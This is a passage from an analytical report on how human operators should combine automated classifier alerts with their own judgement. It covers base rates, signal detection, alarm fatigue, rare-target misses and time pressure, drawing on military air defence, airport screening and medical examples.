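If both kinds of error are equally bad, requiring agreement is the best of the three rules on quiet days, with 167 errors compared with 200 if the crew never fired. In raids, following the classifier alone is best, because this operator is much less accurate and either way of adding the operator's verdict creates more errors than it removes. Acting if either verdict is hostile is best in raids only if a miss is more than about 6.6 times as bad as a wrong shot.

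### Waiting for more evidence

The crew may also be able to wait for a further check, perhaps by asking another aircraft to look. Suppose the check correctly identifies 90% of hostile tracks and mislabels 5% of harmless ones as hostile, and that missing a hostile track is as bad as firing on a harmless one. Of 100 quiet-day alerts, 16 are for hostile tracks. If the crew holds fire on all 100, it misses 16 hostile tracks. If it fires on all 100, it shoots at 84 harmless ones. If it waits for the check and follows the result, it makes about 1.6 misses and 4.2 wrong shots, or about 6 errors in total.

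Waiting also gives an attacker time to strike. If one in ten of the attackers that the check recognises hits the ship before the crew can respond, the total rises to about 7, still less than half the total for holding fire. The crew should stop waiting only if the delay would let more than about 70% of these attackers hit the ship first.

In the raid, the same check is useless for a track that the operator has called "not hostile". Even if the check agrees with the operator, the probability that the track is hostile only falls from 93% to 59%, which is still above the 50% threshold. The crew would fire whatever the result, so it should fire at once. The paper on tuberculous meningitis applies the same principle to medical tests, which are useful only if the result is likely to change the treatment.

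A commander can also forbid any identification until the evidence is good enough. Ralston calculates the effect of limiting each kind of mistaken identification to 1%. Even poor sensors can meet that limit, but the system then gives no identification for a large fraction of aircraft. The crew still has to decide what to do about those aircraft.

### Why the operator needs different evidence

Dividing the odds by three is correct only if the operator's rates of 30% and 90% also hold for the tracks the classifier has flagged. They may not hold if the operator looks at the same radar picture, since both may then misidentify the same tracks, as happens with two classifiers. Suppose the operator says "not hostile" for only half of the false alarms and a quarter of the correct alerts. A "not hostile" verdict then has a likelihood ratio of one half, and a "hostile" verdict has a ratio of 1.5. The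 "hostile" verdict raises the quiet-day probability from 16% to 22%, where independent evidence would have raised it to 57%.

An operator who doesn't realise that the evidence overlaps may fire believing the identification is 57% likely to be correct when the real figure is 22%. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. In their model, people who double-count shared evidence can do worse with a machine's advice than without it, even though the advice is informative. An operator who sees only the machine's label adds no evidence by agreeing with it.

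Human and machine errors can also be negatively correlated, so that one tends to err low where the other errs high. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that a decision maker can then combine the two judgments to guarantee a better expected result. This advantage can shrink when the reviewer sees the machine's answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that people's errors were more like the model's when they had assistance.

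Even independent evidence may add little if one judge is much better than the other. Signal detection theory describes a judge by sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity (d′) is how many standard deviations separate the judge's average reading for threats from its average for harmless cases. The criterion is how much evidence it takes for the judge to say yes. If the readings follow bell curves of equal width, the classifier in the running example has a d′ of about 4.0 and the operator about 1.8.

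In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) calculated the best that a person could do by combining a yes-or-no alert with independent evidence. If the person and the machine each have a d′ of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. If the machine's d′ is 2 and the person's is 1, the pair reaches only 2.06, and a person who gives the alert too little weight will do worse than the machine alone. These gains would be smaller if the person and the machine relied on some of the same evidence.

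*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) applies a similar model to an operator who can authorise or stop a weapon. It measures how much uncertainty about the final action remains once the machine's label is known. In the paper's example, when the machine's d′ was more than double the operator's, less than 20% of the uncertainty remained. A rational operator would seldom have had good reason to overrule the weapon, despite having full authority to do so.

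### Setting the alarm for the pair

How much evidence an operator should require before calling a track hostile depends on whether the classifier has raised an alert. On a quiet day, if misses and false alarms are equally bad, an operator without a classifier should require evidence that is 499 times more probable from a hostile track than from a harmless one. With a classifier, the required ratio falls to about 5 after an alert and rises to nearly 10,000 when there is no alert.

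The classifier's threshold should also depend on the operator. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled a person and an alarm as two noisy channels with partly correlated information. They showed that the best threshold for the person and alarm together differs from the one designers usually choose, which gives the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. The right setting depends on how the person monitors the system, including how much other work they have.

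In the running example, each arrangement below acts on about 100 harmless tracks over 100 quiet days. The figures assume normal distributions and independent evidence.

| Arrangement | Hostile tracks acted on, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Classifier flags 1% of harmless tracks; operator rejects 90% of false alarms and 30% of correct alerts | 133 |
| Stricter classifier flags 0.1% of harmless tracks; no operator | 162 |
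| Classifier flags 0.2% of harmless tracks; operator rejects 50% of false alarms and under 4% of correct alerts | 166 |

The operator has the same d′ in the first and last rows, and only the criterion differs. In the first row, the operator's review does more harm than good, because a stricter classifier alone would catch 29 more attackers with no more wrong shots. With a better combination of settings, the operator and classifier together beat the classifier alone, but only by about 4 attackers.

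A lower alarm threshold can improve performance even though it causes more false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe found this in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007). They also report that in Sorkin and Woods's analysis, a person with an alarm may outperform the person alone only when false alarms are fairly rare. In their own two experiments, each with 12 student pilots, participants did a steering task while watching for aircraft on a collision course. One group's alarm gave equal numbers of false alarms and misses, while the other's gave four false alarms for every miss. The second group detected conflicts much better (a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89) and also steered better, though Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of the improvement. About half of the aircraft were real conflicts, and 70% of the second group's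 alerts were correct. Wickens and Colcombe warned against applying the result where well under half of alerts are correct, as on the quiet day.

### When the base rate is uncertain

Crews often do not know the base rate, but they may only need to know whether it is above or below a break-even point. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the crew should act on an unchecked alert when more than about 1 track in 96 is hostile, or more than about 1 in 33 if the operator has said "not hostile". A crew that cannot tell whether 10% or 30% of tracks are hostile should therefore act either way. A crew that ignores the base rate and fires on every alert is still acting as if the rate were above the break-even point.

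If the plausible range includes the break-even point, the calculation cannot settle the decision, and waiting or taking a less drastic action becomes more attractive. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, proposes software that reports ambiguity and ignorance to the crew along with its estimate. This is more honest than inventing a single percentage, but the crew still has to choose. Ralston expected the reliability of each sensor, rather than the base rate, to be the hardest number to find, and thought estimates of the harm from each error would always depend partly on commanders' judgement.

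Base rates can also change within minutes, so using yesterday's figure is dangerous once a raid has begun. But a burst of alerts is evidence of a raid, because about 29% of tracks raise an alert in a raid, compared with 1.2% on a quiet day. If the crew puts the chance that a raid has started at 1 in 1,000 and 3 of the next 10 tracks raise alerts, that chance rises to about 59%, assuming the classifier's errors are independent. The burst is much weaker evidence if all three tracks are airliners on the same unusual path, because one repeated error could explain all three alerts. The costs can change just as quickly. The process Bodenmüller describes switches to a different table of costs when the alert state goes from peace to tension, or when a track enters the ship's self-defence zone.

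The most serious objection is that a low base rate can become an excuse to dismiss a real attack. An enemy may choose a quiet day because the crew expects nothing, which makes past traffic a poor guide to the risk. Part of the answer is that 16% is still 80 times the probability before the alert, and easily enough to justify a closer look, a radio warning or calling the captain. Bodenmüller's process can also warn the operator when the sensor evidence points strongly to a class of aircraft that the assumed traffic makes very unlikely, so the crew can ask whether the assumption is out of date.

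On the quiet days, the rule has the crew fire only when the operator agrees, so it misses 67 of the 200 hostile tracks. A commander who finds this unacceptable can weight misses more heavily. If a miss is at least 16 times as bad as a wrong shot, the crew should fire on every quiet-day alert, even when the operator objects. It will then shoot at about five harmless aircraft for every attacker.

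## Experiments on base rates in judging alerts

Psychologists have tested in two ways whether people use base rates, and the results seem to conflict. People often ignore a base rate they read in a written problem, but those who judge hundreds of cases in a row adapt to the base rate, sometimes so strongly that they miss a third or more of the rare targets.

### Written problems

In one well-known problem, a taxi hits someone at night and drives off. In this city, 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness, who names the colour correctly 80% of the time, says the taxi was blue. Many people conclude that it was 80% likely to be blue. The correct answer is 41%, because out of 100 taxis the witness would call 29 blue (12 blue ones and 17 green ones), and 12 is 41% of 29. Psychologists call the mistake of ignoring how common each colour is base-rate neglect. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues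 (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, cite research in which doctors made the same kind of mistake, confusing the share of cancers that a mammogram detects with the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. In their example the first figure is 80% and the second is about 7%.

In 1995 Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage attributed much of the error in base-rate problems to the use of percentages. They rewrote the problems in natural frequencies, the counts a person would get by tallying cases one at a time. For example, of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive, while 95 of the other 990 also test positive. The reader only has to see that 8 of the 103 positive tests are correct, because the counts already include the base rate. According to *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, the idea is that human minds are tuned to counts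 gathered from experience and not to percentages.

Presenting base-rate problems with natural frequencies instead of percentages helps, but most people still fail to solve them. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) reviewed twenty years of experiments comparing the two formats. In the 2017 version, 4% of people solved the problems with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found that, among 342 college students, natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

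These problems are a poor guide to what an operator will do at a console. They supply every number, which a ship's crew rarely has, and they ask for a percentage when the crew has to choose an action. Someone who overestimates the chance that a track is hostile may still choose the right action. People who judge well from experience can also fail the same problem when it is written out. Still, three out of four people get the answer wrong even with plenty of time and the easier format, so a commander should tell the crew that about one in six alerts on a quiet day is real, instead of quoting the classifier's error rates.

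Telling people a system's error rate may even make their decisions worse. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, asked 645 people to look for cancers in 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained one. Most participants had help from a simulated AI system that drew boxes around suspicious areas. The best version marked 10 of the 12 cancers, but it also drew boxes on 47 healthy images and one in the wrong place, so only 17% of its boxes were correct. The researchers told some participants what share of cancers the system would mark. This did not reduce misses, and it increased false alarms with the two weaker versions, which marked 33% and 67% of cancers.

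Participants may have mistaken the share of cancers that were marked for the chance that a box was correct, which would be base-rate neglect in a task much like an operator's. But that confusion should have caused the most errors with the best version, where the two figures were far apart (83% and 17%), and the information made no difference to false alarms with that version.

### Alarms that are often false

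Operators usually learn from experience how far to trust an alarm. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted them with cockpit-style alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students showed probability matching, meaning that they responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none of them.

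Matching shows that the students had noticed how reliable the alarms were, but it uses that knowledge poorly. If 75% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones, someone who responds to a random 75% makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for someone who responds to every alarm. A crew that matched on the quiet days of the earlier example would respond to 16% of alerts, and would therefore respond to only about 30 of the 190 hostile tracks that the classifier flagged. Matching is more sensible if the operator has other evidence and uses it to pick which alarms to answer.

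False alarms can also slow people down. Getty and colleagues varied the share of true warnings in a laboratory task and found that people responded more slowly when that share was low. Researchers use the term "cry-wolf effect" for responding late, or not at all, to a true alarm because so many earlier ones were false.

But people can also keep responding to uninformative warnings. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), participants adjusted only partly to how informative a warning was, and they were still responding to worthless warnings at the end of the experiment. They found these warnings especially hard to ignore when they were part of the display being judged, like a hostile symbol drawn on a radar track.

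The best evidence from real operators comes from air traffic control. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined the radar tracks around 495 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers left more alerts unanswered at the centres with more false ones, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

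This is good evidence that false alarms do not always produce a cry-wolf effect, but the controllers had two advantages. The first was that they could see the traffic for themselves, so the alert was seldom their only evidence. When a conflict was hard to picture from the display, they complied less with alerts and relied more on the absence of an alert. The second advantage was that more than half of the alerts were true. In contrast, *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of the 315 conflict alerts at a West African control centre over 11 months were false. The 2009 result does not show that controllers would keep responding promptly to a system like that.

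Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for en-route traffic were nuisances. Their estimate depended partly on whether controllers had responded, so it cannot show whether nuisance alerts cause controllers to ignore real ones.

Hospitals have a similar problem called alarm fatigue. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* (2026) cites research in which 85% to 99% of intensive-care alarms were false or clinically unimportant, and warns that nurses may respond late to real emergencies or disregard them. A nurse with several patients cannot watch every monitor the way a controller watches a screen. The cry-wolf effect is probably strongest when operators, like these nurses, have little information besides the alarm.

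### Misses when targets are rare

An operator who watches the unflagged tracks has to find rare targets without an alarm. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of other objects. They discovered the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

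Later researchers looked for the effect outside the laboratory. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers added 50 cancer cases and 50 healthy ones to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists then read the same 100 cases in a separate session. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a phone game in which players search X-rayed luggage for 78 kinds of banned item, 30 of them extremely rare.

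| Task | When targets were rare | When targets were more common |
|---|---|---|
| Tools among other objects | 30% missed (1% of images had a target) | 7% missed (50% had a target) |
| Cancers in mammograms | 30% missed (normal screening) | 12% missed (50% had cancer) |
| Banned items in the luggage game | 73% missed (item in under 0.15% of bags) | 8% missed (item in over 1% of bags) |

The radiologists' result is the most convincing because the cancers were the same in both settings. However, a test session differs from a working day in other ways. In the game, the rare items were different objects from the common ones and may have been harder to recognise.

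Professional training does not remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested new American screeners on X-ray images of bags. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners went through five sets of bags. Guns, knives and bombs were rare in all but the fourth set, where the screeners were better at finding them.

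A perfectly rational judge would also miss more targets as they became rarer, so the extra misses need not come from carelessness. If readings follow bell curves of equal width, a rational judge with a sensitivity (d′) of 3 who considers misses and false alarms equally bad should miss about 7% of targets when half the images contain one, and about 51% when only 1% do. By that standard, the people who missed 30% of the tools had adapted too little. The extra misses are a mistake when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it is with a bomb in a suitcase.

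### Why people miss more

People might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from harmless objects, demand more evidence, or stop looking too soon. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large shift, but their ability to tell targets from harmless objects did not reliably change. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and the team could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. Neither expertise nor a time limit reliably changed the shift, though experiments with short limits may have used simpler pictures.

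People miss rare targets partly because they stop searching early. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. People also get into the rhythm of pressing "no", and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some misses may be slips caused by this rhythm.

Haste cannot explain the whole low prevalence effect, however. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, reprints the summary of an experiment by Wolfe and Van Wert in which 98% of bags contained a target. Participants raised more false alarms, as expected with a looser criterion, but they did not answer "yes" any faster. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) also rejects early stopping as the explanation for moving displays. A screener finishes with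 each bag, but a radar operator has to keep watching the picture, so on a warship the criterion probably matters more.

The effect also depends on whether people learn if they were right. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback after every case made the shift considerably larger. Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. As clear examples of a category disappear, people may start to include doubtful ones, so a guard who hasn't seen a gun for months might report an umbrella as one. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), experts and novices looked for cancerous blood cells. When cancer was rare, both groups became stricter if they got feedback, but neither shifted significantly without it.

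Knowing that targets are rare may be enough to cause the low-prevalence effect, even without feedback. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 57 students, after some practice, judged blood cells without feedback. Before each block of images, the researchers told the students what share of the cells were cancerous. When the share was 10%, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Most operators know that targets are rare, so the effect may also apply to missile crews and face examiners, who seldom find out the truth straight away.

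The same experiment suggests that people do not always ignore the base rates they are told. The students received no feedback, but they behaved very differently when told the base rate was 10% than when told it was 50%. This is probably because they never had to calculate anything. A person can become more reluctant to say "cancer" without knowing how to work out a probability, and may become too reluctant.

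### Attempts to reduce the misses

Several obvious remedies have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven experiments from 2007 in which Wolfe's team tried methods such as making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only method that helped was inserting short bursts of images with many targets and giving feedback during them, but this also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists other failures, such as using an eye tracker to show people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at.

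Adding more reviewers can increase misses. Epping and colleagues took the majority verdict of seven students on each blood cell. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, misses rose because most students usually gave the wrong answer for cancerous cells. The vote reduced misses when 25% of the cells were cancerous, because individual students then judged those cells correctly more often than not.

Becker and colleagues had more success by planting targets among the real cases. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the real images contained a T. Adding 50 images with a known target, each followed by feedback, helped students find more of the real targets. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Many airports do something similar, mainly to train and monitor screeners, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

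The benefit may not extend to threats that look different from the planted ones. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking showed that planting drew the students' attention to shapes like the planted letter but did not make them check more items. An airport that plants only pistols might do little to help its screeners spot explosives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting did not improve sensitivity over the simpler method of having two people screen each case.

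In Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota's *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), falsely telling participants that they had missed cancers led them to miss fewer real ones but raise more false alarms. When the false feedback covered both misses and false alarms, false alarms rose and misses did not fall. Signing a pledge helped people search for letters but not for cancers in mammograms.

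A less deceptive method is to change the mix of cases on which people get feedback. Epping and colleagues tried this on DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images in contests. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. The researchers mixed in images with known answers, which they used to give users feedback and determine their rewards. Users missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the known images were cancerous than when 20% were. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses, and it let the researchers correct the remaining bias afterwards with a formula. A face-matching unit could use such a correction, but a crew under missile attack would need it to be automatic.

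### When the mix of cases changes

A criterion that people learn from one mix of cases can persist after the mix changes. The airport screeners' improvement carried over to the fifth set of bags, when weapons were rare again. A crew that has just fought off a raid could likewise remain quick to call tracks hostile after the airliners return, and after a quiet month it could hesitate over the first real missile.

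People also learn where to expect a threat. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) placed 70% of the guns and knives in one quarter of the image. Participants found these faster and more accurately than weapons elsewhere. The same habit would help an enemy who attacks from an unusual direction.

An AI aid can worsen people's neglect of base rates if its training data overrepresents one outcome. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. One version was trained on data with far too many dengue cases. Participants found it harder to judge when to follow that version, and its bias and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other. A version trained on balanced data helped to counter the neglect. A classifier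 trained mostly on raids might similarly reinforce a crew's tendency to see attackers on a quiet day.

Telling people that the base rate has changed may help them adapt before they have seen many cases. In another experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, 39 students judged 21 blocks of 48 blood cells in random order. Before each block, the researchers announced whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells were cancerous, and they gave no feedback during the blocks. As the share of cancerous cells rose, misses fell and false alarms increased. The students may have picked up the change from the images, but the announcement probably helped. If so, a captain who announces that a raid has begun could make operators more willing to call a contact hostile before the first missile appears. If the captain is wrong, they would also be more likely to call an airliner hostile.

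## Experiments on review under time pressure

Operators with little time to look must rely more on their expectations and the machine's label. In most experiments that varied the time available, people judged less accurately when they had less time. Results were mixed on whether hurried people follow the machine more and whether following it helps them.

### How a deadline changes a judgement

Psychologists describe quick decisions with evidence-accumulation models. In these models, the judge starts out leaning towards one answer, adds up evidence over time, and responds when the total reaches the boundary for either "hostile" or "harmless". Because the evidence is noisy, setting the boundaries farther apart makes the judge slower but more accurate (the speed-accuracy trade-off). Under a deadline, people move the boundaries closer together or have to answer before reaching either. The initial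 leaning, which comes from the base rate and the alert, is as strong as before, but the judge has less evidence to outweigh it.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 alerts are correct and that both kinds of error are equally bad. The operator should reject an alert only if the evidence is at least four times as probable given a harmless track as given a hostile one. Suppose also that the operator reaches a sensitivity (d′) of 1.8 after nine seconds. If every second brings equally good, independent evidence, sensitivity grows with the square root of time, so it is 1.2 after four seconds and 0.6 after one. The table shows what an operator who used this evidence perfectly would do.

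| Time per alert | False alarms rejected, out of 20 | Correct alerts rejected, out of 80 | Wrong decisions per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 second | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 | 20 |
| 4 seconds | 6 | 3 | 17 |
| 9 seconds | 11 | 4 | 13 |

With one second per alert, this operator correctly chooses to accept nearly everything, but the review then prevents almost no errors. If the operator has 100 seconds for 100 alerts, spending nine seconds on each of 11 alerts and accepting the rest unchecked would prevent about ten times as many errors as spending one second on each. The participants described earlier who tried to check all 82 test answers in 20 minutes may also have spent too little time on each answer.

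Experiments give some support to the idea that people rely more on their expectations under time pressure. In *Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004), people learned from experience how often each of two outcomes occurred. In one comparison, time pressure made them predict the likelier outcome more often, which improved their performance. In the luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues, most weapons were in the same quarter of the image. Participants with five seconds per bag were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter than when it was elsewhere, while those with ten seconds were equally accurate wherever it was.

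### Deadlines that come from a queue

If a reviewer gets 12 alerts in an hour and each takes four minutes to check, the checks fill 48 minutes. If 20 arrive an hour, the reviewer can spend at most three minutes on each to keep up. A reviewer who still takes four minutes falls behind by five alerts every hour and has 40 waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift.

Even at 12 an hour, alerts may have to wait, because they do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and every check takes the same time s, the average wait before a check begins is:

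average wait = ρs / [2(1 − ρ)]

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With four-minute checks and 12 alerts an hour, ρ is 0.8 and the average wait is 8 minutes. Shortening each check to three minutes cuts the wait to just over 2 minutes. A reviewer has good reason to hurry the current check if the next alert might be for a real gun. A manager could get much of the same benefit by reducing alerts to nine an hour. Reviewers could then still take four minutes over each, and the average wait would be 3 minutes.

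Most experiments set a time limit for each case, so their results may be a poor guide to work in a queue. *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* (2023), an honours thesis from the University of Adelaide, cites a face-matching study by Wirth and Carbon in which a time limit on the whole batch harmed performance more than a limit on each pair.

### When hurry helped

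In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. Time pressure made participants follow the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes an earlier experiment by Rice and Keller in which participants who had enough time tended to overrule a good aid too often, and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Participants under time pressure complied with the aid more, and matched or beat it.

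Overruling an accurate aid can add many errors. Suppose the aid is right 95% of the time and a person working alone is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. On a yes-or-no question, they will disagree in 23 cases out of 100, and the aid will be right in 19 of those. People who always trust their own eyes will therefore get 15 more cases wrong than people who always follow the aid.

People who learn to comply with an aid under time pressure can keep complying after the pressure is gone. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task*, gave 72 students two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Students who had to hurry in the first session did just as well in the second, whether or not they had to hurry again. They had found that complying worked, and they kept doing it even when they had time to overrule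 the aid. This helped their scores, but it suggests that giving operators more time after a busy period may not be enough to make them start checking again.

Tunstall and Rice varied how hard the targets were to find, and concluded that time pressure helped only when the targets were difficult. If a target is easy to see, a quick look is already accurate, so people gain little by deferring to the machine.

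*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports two luggage-screening experiments. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image, and worked alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. In the first experiment, participants with an aid saw its advice before inspecting the image, and time pressure harmed performance with or without the aid. In the second, they saw the advice after inspecting the image but before making their final decision, and time pressure harmed only those without an aid. The advice apparently made up for what participants missed in the shorter inspection. Even so, people and aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone.

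### What people skip

Hurried people can work faster, look at less, or both. Rieger and colleagues measured this directly by hiding each X-ray image and letting participants uncover a small part at a time with the mouse. The 45 participants, all novices, each judged 240 bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife. For half of the bags, they had an aid that indicated whether there was a threat, but not where, and was right 85% of the time.

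| | 10 seconds per bag | 5 seconds per bag |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| Sensitivity | 2.81 | 1.96 |
| Share of the image uncovered per second | 11.3% | 14.7% |

Participants with five seconds searched faster, but they also stopped sooner on bags that contained no weapon. A simple model of search predicts this. Someone who finds a knife can stop, on average after looking at half of the objects, but someone who hasn't found one must look at all of them to be sure there is no knife. A deadline therefore shortens the search of harmless bags first, and people declare bags safe after searching only part of them.

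The shorter limit raised misses by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 4.0. Participants also required more evidence before reporting a weapon. Some of the increase in misses may have occurred because the researchers counted a bag as judged harmless if the participant ran out of time. Weapons are rare at real checkpoints, so the low-prevalence effect would probably add to the misses there.

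The aid did not improve accuracy, which was 88.3% without it and 86.3% with it, and participants did not rely on it more when they had less time. With ten seconds, they had good reason to rely on their own judgment, because the aid's sensitivity was 2.59, slightly below theirs. With five seconds, they were much less sensitive than the aid and could have done better by giving it more weight.

Participants uncovered less of the harmless bags when they had the aid's advice, and one participant did not search those bags at all. Searching less saves time when the aid is right, but an operator who does so could miss a weapon that the aid has also missed. The experiment provides little evidence about that danger because the aid missed only two weapons per participant.

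### How much weight people give the machine

An operator may also look at the evidence and still give the machine's answer too much weight. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested this with 28 people who work in pathology, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 pictures of tissue. Two weeks later, they did it again with estimates from a working AI program on the screen. In each round, half of the pictures came with a ten-second countdown. The program was highly accurate on about half of the pictures and often wrong on the others.

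Without the program, the countdown raised the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With the program, errors were smaller and rose only from 11.7 to 12.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers counted a case as automation bias if a participant's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing, and the participant then followed the program to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 judgements, or 7%. It was equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 cases each. The final estimates in these cases were further from the truth with the countdown (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but the cases were so few and the errors so varied that the difference could easily be due to chance.

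The 7% is a share of all judgements, including those where the program was right and could not have misled anyone. When the program was wrong, participants must have given up more than 7% of their correct answers. But some people would have changed their answers after two weeks even without the program, and no group repeated the task without it, so their number is unknown.

The program helped less with the yes-or-no question than with the estimates. Participants moved their estimates across the threshold to agree with it 67 times, and 38 of those changes were for the worse. An operator who has to call a track hostile or harmless also faces a yes-or-no question, so a smaller average error in the estimates might not mean better decisions.

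Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has been given. After adjusting for each participant's own earlier estimate, they found that when the program's figure was 10 points higher, the final answer was 4.1 points higher without the countdown and 4.8 points higher with it. A second measure, reliance, compared how far participants moved from their first estimate with how far they remained from the program's. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the program) to 1 (adopting its figure), reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, a statistically significant increase. It fell by the same amount, 0.06, with each step up in experience of about five years.

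Much of this extra reliance may have been sensible. Someone combining two independent estimates should weight each in inverse proportion to its squared error. The countdown made people's unaided errors about 13% larger, so their squared errors were about 27% larger. If 42% was the right weight to give the program without a countdown, about 48% was right with one, and the participants gave it 49%. However, they also moved towards the program when its figure was worse than their own, and a correct average weight does not help in those cases.

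Time pressure can also make people use a machine more often without changing the quality of the result. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues analysed the work of 16 people, mostly MIT students, who matched missiles to missions. In one run they had five minutes. In the other, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to redo the plan. The odds of heavier use of the automatic planner doubled in the hurried run (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), but the quality of the plans did not differ significantly.

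Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the planner but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others had refused it from the start because they expected to do better by hand. The best plan made under time pressure came from someone who accepted the automatic solution and then changed the assignment of a pair of missiles. The experiment was small and concerned planning, not identification, but it shows that an operator may need to practice with an aid before an emergency to use it during one.

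The Adelaide thesis found that viewing time had little effect. In it, 56 students looked at pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, judged whether each pair showed the same person, saw the answer of a program that was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. Seeing the program's answers raised their accuracy from 84.5% to 89.1%, still below the program's. Viewing time did not significantly affect overall accuracy or how often students changed their answers. With less time, however, they made more mistakes on pairs showing two different people, and in police work such mistakes can lead to a wrongful arrest. The thesis is weak evidence for or against an effect of time, because it was a student project and each participant saw only six wrong answers from the program.

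### Why the results differ

The aid's reliability explains part of the disagreement. In the 2010 drone experiment, the aid was right 95% of the time, so following it was nearly always the best policy. The luggage aid was right 85% of the time, and unhurried participants could do better alone. The kind of error may matter too. In *Understanding reliance on automation*, Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues had 120 people drive a simulated combine harvester with an imperfect obstacle detector. Frequent false alarms led participants to rely on its alarms too little. The luggage aid gave eight false alarms for every miss, which may be one reason hurried participants did not turn to it.

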